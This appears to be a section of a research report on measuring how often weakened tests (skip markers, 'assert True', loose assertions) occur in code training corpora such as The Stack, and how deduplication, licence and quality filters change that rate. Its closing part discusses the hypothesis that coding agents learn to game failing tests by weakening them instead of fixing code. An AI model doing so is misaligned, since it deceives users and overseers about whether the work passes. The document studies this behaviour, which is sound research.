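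For a claim about human habits, $p_{\text{clusters}}$ is probably the best of the three. A thousand copies of a skipped test most likely reflect one person's decision to skip it and a thousand decisions to copy the file. However, $p_{\text{clusters}}$ can undercount if many people independently add the same marker to copies of the same file.

A study can get all three figures from one labeled sample of `stack-v3-full`. Hugging Face gives the cluster number of every file long enough to compare, so the study can count the files in each cluster from the metadata. It can then divide each labeled test file's sampling weight by the count for its cluster, and use the published rule for stars, forks, licenses and age to identify the files that are kept. For rates per test case, it divides the weight of every test case in a file by the same count.

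The difference between the rates in `stack-v3-full` and `stack-v3-train` would reflect quality filtering as well as deduplication. The filters run after deduplication in version 3, and Hugging Face gives the same order for version 2. If a filter rejects the copy that deduplication kept, the discarded copies presumably stay out of the dataset.

Running a detector on the training set can also produce needless "cannot tell" labels, because deduplication removes any file that had a near-copy in a more popular repository, and the detector may need that file. Labeling files in their full repositories first, then checking which ones are in the training set, avoids this problem.

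### Different procedures in versions 1 and 2

The three versions had different deduplication rules, and the amount of code removed differed even more:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity needed for a match | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Size before near-deduplication | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Size after near-deduplication | 2.9 TB | 32.1 TB | 99.3 TB |
| Share of volume removed | 55% | 52% | 13% |

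A stricter threshold should leave more near-copies in place. With five-token runs, a threshold of 0.85 would merge the skipped copy with its original only in files of at least 71 tokens, instead of 34. Yet near-deduplication removed a far larger share of version 1 than of version 3. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, the team building version 3 discovered that a bug had made version 2's pipeline discard more files than intended, which partly explains the result for version 2. Large data files may also heavily influence these volumes, so the percentages are not a good guide to how many test files were removed.

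In the first release of version 1, for which file counts are available, near-deduplication removed 38.6% of the permissively licensed files, including 36% of the Python files and 39% of the Java files. Kocetkov and colleagues required every file in a cluster to resemble at least one file that they kept. Several files from a long chain could therefore remain, whereas version 3 keeps exactly one.

Version 2 compared files only within each programming language, while version 3 compares them across all languages. A JavaScript test and a nearly identical TypeScript copy can now fall in the same cluster, so popularity can also determine which language the test is counted under.

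The label "version 1" is not precise enough, because Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists three releases. The last one used stronger near-deduplication and shrank the deduplicated set from 3 TB to 2.7 TB.

### Which licenses the corpus includes

A permissive license, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, lets people reuse code with few conditions. A copyleft license, such as the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. The Stack excludes copyleft code, partly because some developers who wrote that code object to its use in training.

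For version 3, Hugging Face classifies each file in four steps:

1. Find files whose names suggest a license, such as `LICENSE`, `COPYING` or `README`.
2. Run ScanCode, a license detector, on their text.
3. Apply each detected license to every file in the same directory and the directories below it.
4. Label a file "permissive" if it has at least one permissive license and no conflicting one, "no license" if the detector found none, and "non-permissive" otherwise.

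Suppose a repository has an MIT license at the top and a copy of a GPL library, with its own license file, in `src/lib`. The files in `src/lib` then have both licenses, so the whole directory is non-permissive and its tests are excluded, while the project's own tests remain.

Both releases of version 3 include only files with a permissive license or no license. Each file has a license label, so researchers can compare permissive code with unlicensed code. This comparison is worthwhile because unlicensed repositories are more likely to be homework or private experiments. Researchers cannot use either release, even `stack-v3-full`, to measure the effect of excluding copyleft code, because both omit that code.

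Version 1 excluded much more. Kocetkov and colleagues found no license for 82% of the 137 million repositories they downloaded, and they left those repositories out. This also altered the mix of languages:

| Language | Files under any license or none | Permissive files | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 23.3 million | 12.1 million | 52% |
| TypeScript | 75.8 million | 19.4 million | 26% |
| Python | 106.9 million | 23.6 million | 22% |
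| Java | 279.2 million | 43.0 million | 15% |

If Java developers disabled tests more often than Go developers, the license rule alone would lower the overall rate, because it removes most of the Java and only half of the Go. Reporting each language separately avoids this problem.

### Comparing with copyleft code

Measuring the effect of excluding copyleft code requires an outside collection. The cleanest would be a new crawl of copyleft repositories as they stood in August 2025, with the same limits on forks and file sizes, the same detector and the same way of counting duplicates. If a share $c$ of all test cases is in copyleft code, the rate for both kinds of code together is

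$$p_{\text{all}} = (1-c)\,p_{\text{released}} + c\,p_{\text{copyleft}}$$

If 2% of test cases are weakened in the released code and 4% in copyleft code, and copyleft code's share of all test cases, $c$, is 10%, the combined rate is 2.2%. Only about 2.5% of the repositories in the version 1 download had a GPL-type license, but many of those projects may be large, so their share of test cases could be higher. The missing copyleft code matters for claims about programmers in general, or about companies that may train on it too, but not for claims about a model trained on version 3, which excludes it.

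The Heap, an existing collection of copyleft code in 57 languages, offers a less exact comparison. Popescu (2025) describes it in a master's thesis, *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*. For each language, Popescu gathered up to 50,000 repositories created up to August 2024, starting with the most starred. Comparing The Heap with all of version 3 would therefore mostly compare popular projects with ordinary ones. A study would have to choose permissive repositories with similar star counts, languages and creation dates. It would also have to count each unique file once, because Popescu removed exact duplicates within The Heap.

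### License errors

License filters also separate permissive from copyleft code imperfectly, because people copy files between projects and license detectors make mistakes. Popescu collected about 35 million files from repositories with strong copyleft licenses and looked for exact copies in public training datasets. Of 263 million files in The Stack, 6.14% matched. Some of these may be correctly licensed, since a copyleft project may legally contain a file that it took from a permissive one. The comment at the top of a file is more direct evidence, and in 0.78% of the files it names a strong copyleft license.

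Popescu checked only Java for version 2. After he removed duplicates within his own collection, about 3 million copyleft files remained. Roughly 900,000 of them had an exact copy in version 2 and another 800,000 had a near-copy, together more than half. However, he compared runs of seven characters instead of five tokens, and Java files share a lot of boilerplate, so some of the near-copies may have separate origins.

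*Cracks in The Stack* traces files in version 2 to the project where they first appeared, using World of Code, a database of the histories of nearly all public repositories. Of the 583 million files in the larger training set, 15.5% occurred in several projects. For 67.4% of those, version 2 listed a project other than the original. Most of these errors did not affect the license, or only confused permissive code with unlicensed code. About 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the total, came from projects with restrictive licenses.

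Kocetkov and colleagues misclassified three weak copyleft licenses as permissive in the first release of The Stack. They later removed the affected files, which made up less than 0.5% of the Python data. Errors this small matter legally, but they would barely change the rate of weakened tests. Even if 6% of test cases had the wrong license label and a rate two percentage points higher than the rest, including them would raise the overall rate by only 0.12 percentage points.

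### What a snapshot leaves out

For each repository, version 3 contains the files on the default branch, usually called `main`, at the latest commit before the crawl. It misses deleted tests and most brief skips because it has no earlier versions of these files. It also leaves out other branches. Many temporary skips may never reach the default branch, because developers often work on a separate branch and clean up before merging.

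Most forks the crawler skipped are probably near-identical to the original, so including them would mainly have added copies and moved $p_{\text{files}}$ further from $p_{\text{clusters}}$. But some forks' maintainers deliberately change the tests, for example when a company disables those that need the original project's servers.

Some models are nevertheless trained on edits. Lozhkov and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on pull requests (proposed changes to a project, with their discussion) as well as source files. They kept only requests that someone had approved or merged, and included the code before and after each change. These requests make up 19.5 billion of the 913 billion unique tokens in the largest model's training data, or about 2%. A pull request that adds a skip marker shows the model a test being weakened, perhaps with a reviewer's comment. Measuring how often this happens would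 require a separate count, with changes as the unit. Version 3 includes no pull requests.

A snapshot can also contain old code. *Cracks in The Stack* reports that 17.3% of the files in version 2's larger training set had a newer version in at least one public project. The median commit date of those newer versions was June 2020, more than three years before the archive snapshot behind version 2. The builders took the latest revision of each repository's main branch, so most of the outdated files are probably copied from other projects and were never updated.

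Developers later re-enabled 30% of the disabled tests that Kim and colleagues tracked. Anyone who copied the code while such a test was disabled also copied the skip marker, which may remain in the copy years after the original project re-enabled the test. A skip marker in the corpus therefore doesn't prove that the original project gave up on the test. Near-deduplication should remove some of these stale copies, because the original project usually has more stars. Only 10.2% of files in a smaller version 2 training set, limited to 17 programming languages, had a newer version, but deduplication may not be the reason, because this set overlapped only partly with the larger one.

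For each skipped test in its sample, a study could look up the file in World of Code and check whether any later version lacks the skip marker. It could then separately report the share of skipped tests that developers had switched back on. Those tests should still count as skipped when measuring what a model learns from, because the model trains on the old version.

*Cracks in The Stack* found that an even larger group, 58% of the files, were first versions that nobody had ever modified. If test files are similar, which the paper does not examine, most weakened tests in them were weak from their first commit. Some of these files may have been developed privately for years before someone uploaded them in a single commit, so any earlier weakening would not appear in the public history. The paper suggests that unmodified code had little use and may be of low quality, but presents this as an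 inference without direct evidence.

### Code that AI models wrote

Version 3 ends on August 7, 2025, when coding agents were already writing and committing code on their own. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of these agents: their accounts, standard phrases in commit messages, tags in authors' names, and settings files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `.cursorrules`. The number of commits it could attribute to agents rose from about 75,000 in December 2024 to 320,000 a month by mid-2025.

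These counts are lower bounds, and a single detection method can miss nearly all of an agent's work. A search for the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits, but also searching for its standard phrases in commit messages raised the total to 850,157. Only 843 commits were recognizable as the work of OpenAI's Codex, while a separate dataset contained 814,522 of its pull requests. Codex's changes usually reach a project through a type of merge that removes the agent's name from the commit record.

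Visible agents had still reached very few repositories. The projects with commits from the main agents up to November 2025 and all repositories in the pull-request dataset total at most about 244,000, or roughly 0.1% of the number of repositories in the full version 3. The share would be higher among recent code, because most of the corpus is older than these agents. Khosravani and Mockus also found that sampled commits by one agent, OpenHands, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects.

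AI help that is less visible than an agent's is probably far more common. When a programmer accepts an editor's suggestion or pastes in a chatbot's answer, the commit usually looks like any other. Khosravani and Mockus cite a 2023 GitHub survey in which 92% of developers used AI coding tools, but such surveys don't reliably measure how much code the tools wrote. The share of AI-written tests in version 3 is therefore unknown and could be much larger than the count of agents suggests.

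Version 3 contains only one of the four kinds of evidence, the settings files, because the others are in the commit history. Searching the file paths in the metadata would find repositories with a `CLAUDE.md` or an `AGENTS.md`. By April 2026, 63.6% of projects with Claude settings files also had commits attributed to Claude, so a settings file does not prove that an agent wrote code in the repository, and it gives no information about any particular test.

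### Comparing versions 1 to 3 by date

Comparing rates over time might show whether AI tools have changed how often tests are weak, because Version 1 predates most programmers' use of those tools. But the three published datasets also differ in license rules, deduplication and sources, so their raw rates are not comparable.

A fairer comparison would start from the releases without near-deduplication, keep only permissively licensed files, and count identical files once. It would run the same detector and the same near-deduplication on all three versions, so that version 2's bug and the different thresholds don't affect the result. It would also have to assign languages by one method, since version 1 used file extensions and the later versions used a classifier.

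Age is harder to account for. Version 3 still contains many repositories from version 1, now three years older, and older projects have had more time to accumulate skipped tests. A study could instead compare projects when they were about four years old, using those created in early 2018 from version 1 and those created in mid-2021 from version 3. Version 1 does not list creation dates, but version 3 gives them for repositories that still exist.

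Version 3 also allows a comparison of older and newer repositories under a single set of rules. It records a modification time for each file, although an archive made by Git normally gives every file the time of the repository's last commit. If the crawler preserved those times, a study could compare repositories last changed in 2020, before GitHub Copilot appeared, or earlier with ones last changed in 2025. However, most of the older group would be abandoned repositories, where nobody is re-enabling skipped tests.

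None of these designs separates the effect of AI from other changes between 2021 and 2025. Test frameworks changed, for example as Java projects moved from `@Ignore` to `@Disabled`, and the mix of people on GitHub probably changed too. A larger rise in repositories with agents' settings files than in similar repositories without them would be better evidence, though projects that adopt agents may already have had different testing habits. A study could also use World of Code to find the commit that added each skip marker in its sample and check it for an agent's signature. This would identify some of the skips that agents added, but a commit without a signature could still contain code written by a model.

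## How quality filters change the rate

A quality filter drops files or repositories that its designers consider poor training material. Hardly any published filters check whether a test is strict, but a filter still changes the share of weakened tests if it removes weakened and sound tests at different rates.

Let $\theta$ be the share of test files that contain a weakened test before filtering, and $\theta'$ the share afterwards. If a share $s_w$ of those files survives, and a share $s_c$ of the clean test files, then

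$$\frac{\theta'}{1-\theta'} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times \frac{s_w}{s_c}$$

The terms in $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are odds, meaning the number of affected files per clean file. The filter multiplies the odds by the survival rate of affected files divided by that of clean files. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test files (2%) are affected, and a filter keeps 30% of the affected files and 60% of the clean ones. Then 60 affected files and 5,880 clean ones survive, and the rate falls to 1.0%. A filter that removes the same share of both groups leaves the rate at 2%.

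When several filters run in sequence, their ratios multiply, as long as each ratio is computed on the files that reached that filter. The formula also works for test cases instead of files, but the ratio will then usually be closer to 1. Most filters keep or drop whole files, so a skipped test in a file with 30 sound tests is kept or dropped along with them.

### Line lengths, encoded data and generated files

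The Stack's own filters look at the shape of the text and never at what a test checks. Lozhkov and colleagues describe the rules for version 2, and version 3 uses nearly the same ones. Some test files will fail them anyway:

| Rule for dropping a file | Test files it probably catches |
|---|---|
| Lines average over 100 characters, or one exceeds 1,000 | Tests with a long expected output pasted into one string |
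| Under 25% of characters are letters | Tests that consist mostly of tables of numbers |
| Encoded data runs past 1,024 characters or fills half the file | Tests of image or encryption code, with the sample data inside |
| Over 100,000 lines | Enormous machine-written tests |
| A phrase such as "automatically generated" is in the first five lines | Tests written by a test generator |

The tests in the first three rows are probably stricter than average, since a developer who pastes in a complete expected output usually wants an exact match. But a Python file containing only a test with `assert True` passes every rule. If this reasoning is right, the survival ratio is slightly above 1, so the filters raise the rate a little.

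Quality filters can't change the rate much in Python because they remove so few files. The Stack v2 had 56.93 million Python files after deduplication and 56.19 million in its largest training set, a loss of 1.3%. Suppose that test files are lost at the same rate and that 2% of them contain test-weakening patterns before filtering. If the filters removed none of the files with these patterns, the rate would rise to 2.03%. If they removed such files at ten times the average rate, it would fall to 1.8%.

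Java and JavaScript lost far more, 60% and 39% of their files. The remaining files totaled 199.7 GB for Java and 200.0 GB for JavaScript, so a limit of about 200 GB per language almost certainly explains most of the loss. Such a limit does not affect the rate within a language if it drops files at random, but it gives that language less weight in an overall rate. Version 3 limits JavaScript, HTML, XML and JSON in this way, but not Java.

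### Minimum star counts

Some model developers discard unpopular repositories before looking at any files. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) crawled GitHub for the 3-billion-parameter model in *daVinci-LLM* and kept only repositories with at least 10 stars. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) set the same minimum for the pull requests in NVIDIA's data for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

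There is evidence against filtering code by stars. In *OpenCoder*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one on all their code and the other only on code from repositories with at least five stars. The second model had a lower training loss but did worse on programming problems. The researchers suspect that the popular code was better but less varied. BigCode's *SantaCoder: don't reach for the stars!* (2023) had reported a similar result for a model trained on version 1 of The Stack.

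Neither experiment measured what happens to tests. Popular projects are more likely to have tests, so a minimum star count should remove a smaller share of test code than of other code. It is harder to predict whether the remaining tests are weaker or stronger, for the reasons given earlier. Suppose 40% of test cases are in repositories with at least 10 stars, and 1.5% of those test cases are weakened, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A 10-star minimum then lowers the rate from 2.1% to 1.5%, a survival ratio of 0.71. If the two rates were swapped, the filter would raise the overall rate from 1.9% to 2.5%.

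A minimum star count is the easiest filter to evaluate. Version 3 records every repository's stars, so a study that has labeled a sample of test cases can calculate the effect of any minimum without labeling more.

### OpenCoder's rules

Huang and colleagues also wrote one of the most detailed public sets of filtering rules. Their corpus, RefineCode, has about 960 billion tokens, and they filtered it with more than 130 rules, compared with about 15 for the first two versions of The Stack. Each rule gives a file a score and removes it if the score is past a threshold. Several rules affect tests or stubs directly:

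| What the rule measures | Removes the file if | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with an `assert` statement | over 40% of lines | Such files are often tests, with simple and repetitive code |
| Lines with "TODO", "FIXME" or a prompt to insert code | over 1% of lines | Models would learn to write placeholders instead of code |
| Python functions per line | over 0.2 | The functions may be too simple |
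| Lines that import something (Python) | over 30% of lines | The file has little logic of its own |

Another rule counts `pass` statements in Python, which should affect empty functions and tests that catch failures and ignore them. Huang and colleagues don't give a threshold for this rule in the paper. They refer readers to their released code for exact values, which can differ by language.

The assertion rule treats a high density of checks as a fault, and a test with no assertions can never break it. The rule on functions per line penalizes short tests, whether or not they check anything. Here is what both rules would do to a Python file with ten tests, each after two blank lines, and one line at the top that imports the code under test:

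| Each test contains | Functions per line | Assertion lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assertion, strict or `assert True` | 0.24 | 24% | removed |
| One assertion, with a skip marker above the test | 0.19 | 19% | kept |
| Three assertions | 0.16 | 49% | removed |
| Three function calls and no assertion | 0.16 | 0% | kept |
| Three lines of preparation and one assertion | 0.14 | 14% | kept |

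The rules keep the file in the second row because each skip marker adds a line without adding a function. They remove the file in the third row because of its three assertions, and would have kept it if its tests had checked nothing. These results assume that blank lines count. If they don't, the rules keep only the last file, so whether the rules favor skipped tests could depend on how the program counts lines. Many ordinary tests resemble the last row, and these two rules should not remove them. The assertion rule will also rarely affect JavaScript tests written for Jest, which use `expect`.

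The placeholder rule probably lowers the rate the most. It removes any file with fewer than 100 lines that contains even one "TODO". Developers who disable a test often leave a note such as "TODO: turn back on after the tax change", and unfinished functions often have one too. But the rule misses cases without such a note, such as a function that just returns 18.00 or a skip marker with no explanation. The filtered corpus may therefore have fewer skipped tests in total but a larger share that labelers have to mark "cannot tell".

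Other developers have adopted these OpenCoder rules. Qin and colleagues applied them to their own crawl, which left about 187 billion tokens, and added 220 billion tokens from an NVIDIA dataset that had been through the same filters. They describe the filtering as an assessment by a lightweight model, but Huang and colleagues describe handwritten rules for filtering source code.

In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun counted how many rules each file broke, using a modified version of OpenCoder's rules. Keeping only files that broke none removed too much code, while no filtering left too much noise. Keeping files that broke up to six rules gave the best benchmark results.

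That choice would also change the rate of weakened tests. The file with three assertions per test breaks one rule in the table, so a strict filter removes it and StepFun's probably keeps it. With a limit of six, a single rule decides the fate of fewer files, so the survival ratio is likely to be closer to 1. Knowing that developers "used OpenCoder's filters" is therefore not enough to estimate what happened to the tests.

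### Classifiers and model scores

Some newer filters rely on classifiers trained on a language model's judgments, like the one in *Textbooks Are All You Need*. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, built such classifiers for 11 programming languages. For each language, a model sorted 50,000 files into seven roles, one of which was testing. A second model scored code quality from 0 to 10. Three small classifiers then processed the whole corpus, and a file had to pass all of these conditions:

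1. Its role is not "exclude", a category for generated, empty, stub and comment-only files.
2. Its score for algorithmic relevance, meaning that it contains explicit problem-solving logic, reaches a threshold (0.85 for Python).
3. Its quality score is at least 3.

The quality condition alone excludes only 8% of the Python files, and the relevance condition accounts for most of the filtering. Tests remained among Python files with very high relevance scores, but their share was no larger than before. This is expected because most tests contain little algorithmic logic.

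The selection affects some test-weakening patterns more than others. The instructions for assigning roles put empty files and stubs under "exclude" before the step that identifies tests. Any file with fewer than 50 characters goes there automatically, including one that contains only `def test_rate_is_applied():` and `assert True`. The filter should therefore remove some of the emptiest test files. But adding a single skip marker to a long file will barely change the numerical summary that the classifiers use, which covers up to 8,192 tokens of code. The relevance score also depends on the file's path, so the filter could keep a test in one folder and remove the same test in another.

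Tu and colleagues ran the same selection on version 3 of The Stack, which makes their result directly relevant here. After some cleaning, the training set had 632.5 million files in the 11 languages, and the selection kept 127.1 million (20%). The share kept varies greatly between languages and between filters:

| Language | The Stack v2, after all filters (Lozhkov and colleagues) | OpenCoder's rules (Huang and colleagues) | UltraData-Code's selection from The Stack v3 (Tu and colleagues) |
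|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 99% | 53% | 25% |
| Java | 40% (size limit) | 58% | 25% |
| JavaScript | 61% (size limit) | 36% | 13% |
| C++ | 98% | 74% | 26% |
| C# | 95% | 65% | 21% |
| Go | 93% | 75% | 11% |
| Ruby | 98% | 53% | 20% |

These percentages show how much each filter could change the rate, but they don't give a survival ratio because they cover all files and don't separate weakened tests from sound ones. The Stack's heuristics can change the rate only slightly in Python, whereas a filter that drops three-quarters of the files could change it several-fold if it kept one kind of test more often than the other.

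Like the license rules, quality filters can change the overall rate just by changing the mix of languages. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of JavaScript and Go tests, and 3% of the JavaScript tests and 1% of the Go tests are weakened, so the overall rate is 2%. If tests survive at the rates in the OpenCoder column, the overall rate falls to about 1.6%, though neither language's rate has changed.

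UltraData-Code also adds synthetic tests. A model turned selected files into 81.2 million programming exercises, each with a task, an explanation, a solution and some checks. The filter for these records required all four parts to be present, but a record can meet that requirement with poor checks. The main training experiments left the checks out, but the released dataset includes them. Anyone who trains on the full records needs a separate count for the synthetic tests.

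### Folder and repository rules

A filter on file location can remove nearly all tests at once. *MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built data to teach models to use software tools, kept only folders such as `docs`, `examples`, `tutorials` and `guides` from the repositories it accepted. This removes tests in a normal `tests` folder, whether they are strict or not. The few tests that remain are probably demonstrations, and a pytest tutorial may contain skipped tests simply to show how skipping works. The rate of test-weakening patterns in the remaining tests could therefore be high without showing how developers treat their own tests.

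The repository filter in NVIDIA's midtraining recipe, by contrast, probably raises the share of test code. Singhal and colleagues mapped the imports in each repository, for 14 languages, and kept repositories in which at least 20% of the code files (10% for Ruby) are linked by an import to another file in the same repository. They wanted to exclude collections of unrelated scripts, exercises and snippets, such as a folder of 30 independent homework scripts. A test normally imports the code it tests, so having tests helps a repository pass. For example, a project with only `prices.py` and `test_prices.py` easily meets the threshold.

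This filter would probably remove many of the empty tests that beginners write as placeholders and keep the larger projects where forgotten skips accumulate. If so, its survival ratio would be below 1 for empty tests and above 1 for forgotten skips. These changes could cancel out in a single rate for all weakened tests.

### Fewer tests, or a different share of weak ones

A filter can change how much test code a corpus contains, how much of that test code is weakened, or both. Let $t$ be the share of the corpus's tokens that are in tests, and $w$ the share of those test tokens that belong to weakened tests. The share of all tokens that belong to weakened tests is then

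$$e = t \times w$$

Suppose a filter halves $t$ from 10% to 5% and raises $w$ from 2% to 3%. Tests are now worse on average, but $e$ falls from 0.20% to 0.15%, so the same number of training tokens contains fewer weakened tests. The filter looks harmful if a report gives only $w$ and helpful if it gives only $e$.

Whether $w$ or $e$ matters more depends on how models learn. $w$ is the better guide if a model mainly learns what a typical test looks like once it has started writing one, while $e$ is better if the number of examples matters. It seems safest to report both.

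### Measuring the change one step at a time

To measure the effect of filtering in version 3 of The Stack, one detector can run on the whole of `stack-v3-full` and `stack-v3-train`, at least for patterns that a program can find reliably, such as skip markers and `assert True`. Patterns that need human judgment require a labeled sample, and one sample from `stack-v3-full` is enough for every filter:

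1. Label the sampled test cases in their complete repositories, before any filtering.
2. For each test file, record whether it survives near-deduplication, each of The Stack's heuristics and the size limits.
3. Do the same for any filter that other developers use, such as a minimum of 10 stars or OpenCoder's rules.
4. Apply the steps in order. After each one, calculate the number of test cases left, their share of all tokens and the share that are weakened, separately for each language and pattern.
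5. Look up the files in `stack-v3-train` to check that the simulated steps keep and drop the same files as the real ones.

Step 5 should match files by repository and path, since their text may have changed when the builders replaced personal data in the training set with placeholders. For example, a test may check that a function turns `Ann@Example.com` into `ann@example.com`. If the same placeholder replaces both addresses, the test seems to check that the function leaves the address unchanged. The test was sound when the developer wrote it, so the label should come from the original text, with a note that the model trained on a damaged version.

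Here is a hypothetical result for one language, assuming that weakened tests are as long as other tests:

| After this step | Test cases | Weakened ($w$) | Survival ratio | Test share of tokens ($t$) | Weakened share of tokens ($e$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 100,000 | 2.00% | | 8% | 0.16% |
| Near-deduplication | 60,000 | 1.75% | 0.87 | 7% | 0.12% |
| The Stack's heuristics | 59,000 | 1.76% | 1.01 | 7% | 0.12% |
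| At least 10 stars | 24,000 | 1.50% | 0.85 | 12% | 0.18% |
| OpenCoder's rules | 12,000 | 1.80% | 1.20 | 6% | 0.11% |

Two of the filtering steps substantially lower the share of weakened tests, but the last step reverses much of that change. Comparing only the first and last rows hides this, because the share falls only from 2.00% to 1.80% overall. The star filter also lowers $w$ while raising $e$, because popular projects in this example have many more tests.

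The effect attributed to each filter depends on the order in which the filters run. If a file contains a "TODO" and is in a repository without stars, whichever filter runs first removes it. Huang and colleagues faced this problem when they tuned their thresholds, and looked at the files that only one rule affected. A study could similarly report what each filter removes when it runs alone and when it runs last. A large difference between the two means that the filters mostly remove the same files.

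Sample size matters more for severe filters than for mild ones. With 14,458 labeled test cases and a rate of 2%, about 289 are weakened. If The Stack's heuristics removed 4 of them, the exact 95% interval for the loss would be about 0.4% to 3.5%, ignoring clustering. Between 96.5% and 99.6% of the weakened tests would therefore survive, which is precise enough to show that the heuristics barely change the rate. OpenCoder's rules keep about half of all Python files. If they kept about half of the 289 weakened tests, the margin of error on that survival rate would be about 6 percentage points, and it could easily double because tests in the same file survive or disappear together. A survival ratio of 0.9 would then be indistinguishable from 1. Measuring a severe filter's effect precisely requires more repositories or extra sampling of files with flagged tests.

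### Undisclosed filters

None of this gives a figure for commercial models, whose developers seldom disclose their training data. Their filters may be stricter than the public ones, may be designed to remove bad tests, or may remove most tests.

The survival formula shows how much this ignorance matters. If 2% of tests are weakened in the raw code, a filter with a survival ratio of 0.5 lowers the rate to 1.0%, and one with a ratio of 2 raises it to 3.9%. There is no evidence that the ratios for closed laboratories fall within that range. Even if they did, we could not calculate how many weakened tests the model had seen, because the amount of test code left in the corpus would still be unknown.

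## What the rate can say about how models behave

The claim that coding models learned to weaken tests from people has four premises:

1. Code that weakens tests is in the pretraining corpus.
2. Models learn to write such code from the corpus.
3. They write it when a test is failing.
4. Reinforcement learning then makes the behavior more common.

A prevalence figure directly supports only the premise that the code is in the corpus, and the other premises need evidence about models. The corpus premise is also the easiest to satisfy. Even if weakened tests made up only 0.01% of the 4.9 trillion tokens in The Stack v3's training set, a model trained on that set would train on about 490 million tokens of them. The main objection to this premise is that a commercial model may have trained on a different corpus.

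### Models trained on flawed code

The best evidence that models learn bad patterns from their training code comes from research on code smells, the equivalent of test smells in ordinary code. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) reviews the early audits, including a 2022 study in which Siddiq and colleagues looked for smells in three training sets and trained small models on them. The most frequent smells in the training sets were also the most frequent in the models' code. However, Siddiq and colleagues did not analyze the correlation statistically or test for causation, and the same smells could be frequent in both simply because some flaws are common in all code.

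In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, each with a description, using 686 Semgrep rules for security, maintainability and other problems. They then fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one on all the functions and the other only on those without a detected problem. Each copy wrote the same 551,641 functions from their descriptions.

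| | Full training set | Code from the model trained on all functions | Code from the model trained on clean functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a quality issue | 4.98% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 0.84% | 7.13% | 6.68% |

The two models solved 51% and 50% of the problems in a programming benchmark. Cleaning the data therefore reduced quality issues by 63% with little or no loss of ability, which is good evidence that flaws in training code cause flaws in generated code. But removing the functions with syntax errors barely changed the rate of such errors, so most of them were probably the models' own mistakes rather than errors learned from the corpus.

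The similarity between 4.98% and 5.85% is partly a coincidence. Maintainability problems made up about 20% of the issues in the training set but 65% of those in the generated code. For example, the model often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, which people seldom do. A model's overall rate of weakened tests could likewise match the corpus's rate even if its mix of skipped tests and loose assertions were quite different.

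The experiment changed only the fine-tuning data, after the model had pretrained on 2 trillion tokens of code and text, so some of the remaining 2.16% may come from pretraining. Improta and colleagues also used the same Semgrep rules to clean the data and to score the results, so any kind of flaw that Semgrep misses stayed in the training set and went uncounted in the output.

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, repaired flawed code instead of removing it. They found more than 200,000 code smells in the 450,000 Python functions of the widely used CodeSearchNet dataset, and about two-thirds were names that broke conventions. A tool based on a language model rewrote the functions and removed 91.6% of the smells. Fine-tuning two models on the rewritten functions reduced smells in the code they generated by 79.6% and 83.1%. These reductions appear to be measured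 against the models before any fine-tuning, so part of the drop may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the cleaner code.

Xue and colleagues also had three other models write 1,000 functions each from descriptions in the same dataset. Dividing their counts by the number of functions shows how far the models' rates can be from those in human code:

| Smells per 1,000 functions | CodeSearchNet | CodeLlama | DeepSeek-Coder | MagiCoder |
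|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name that breaks conventions | 296 | 93 | 116 | 115 |
| Too many parameters | 29 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Nested block with only `pass` | 5.4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Variable assigned to itself | 1.0 | 15 | 1 | 0 |

Of these patterns, a block containing only `pass` is the closest to a swallowed failure, and all three models wrote fewer such blocks than people did. CodeLlama, however, assigned variables to themselves 15 times as often as people did. The comparison is rough because these models trained on far more than CodeSearchNet, but it gives no reason to expect a model to copy a corpus rate exactly.

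### From code smells to gamed tests

None of these studies is about tests. Improta and colleagues excluded every function with "test" in its name, along with placeholder functions containing only `pass`. But `assert True` is a pattern in text like any other, so a model trained on more tests that contain it would probably write more of them when asked for tests.

The smell experiments support the premise that models learn patterns from their corpus, but they provide little evidence about what a model does when a test fails. In those experiments, the model writes a new function from a description. A coding agent that games a test starts with a working test, sees that the code fails it, and chooses between repairing the code and changing the test. A model could write many loose assertions in new tests without ever loosening an existing one. Gaming a test also usually goes against what the user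 wants, unlike using too many parameters.

### How often people weaken a failing test

The overall rate is the share of all test cases in a corpus that are weakened. The conditional rate is the share of test failures that developers resolve by weakening the test. The conditional rate matters more for how models behave because an agent in reinforcement learning usually starts with a failing test.

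The two rates are related. Suppose each test case fails $f$ times a year on average, developers weaken the test after a share $c$ of these failures, and each weakening lasts $d$ years. If $p_0$ is the share of test cases that were weak from the start, and the project's habits do not change, the overall rate is roughly

$$p \approx p_0 + f\,c\,d$$

because developers weaken $f c$ tests per test case each year, and each one stays in the code for $d$ years. The formula works for low rates and ignores deleted tests.

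Suppose that in two projects, 2% of test cases are weak, including 0.5% that were weak from the start, and weakenings last two years. If each test case in the first project fails once every two years, then $c$ is 1.5%, and its developers almost always deal with failures without weakening the test. If each test case in the second fails once every 20 years, $c$ is 15%. The projects look the same in a snapshot, but a model that imitated the second project's developers would respond to a failure by weakening the test ten times as often as one that imitated the first's.

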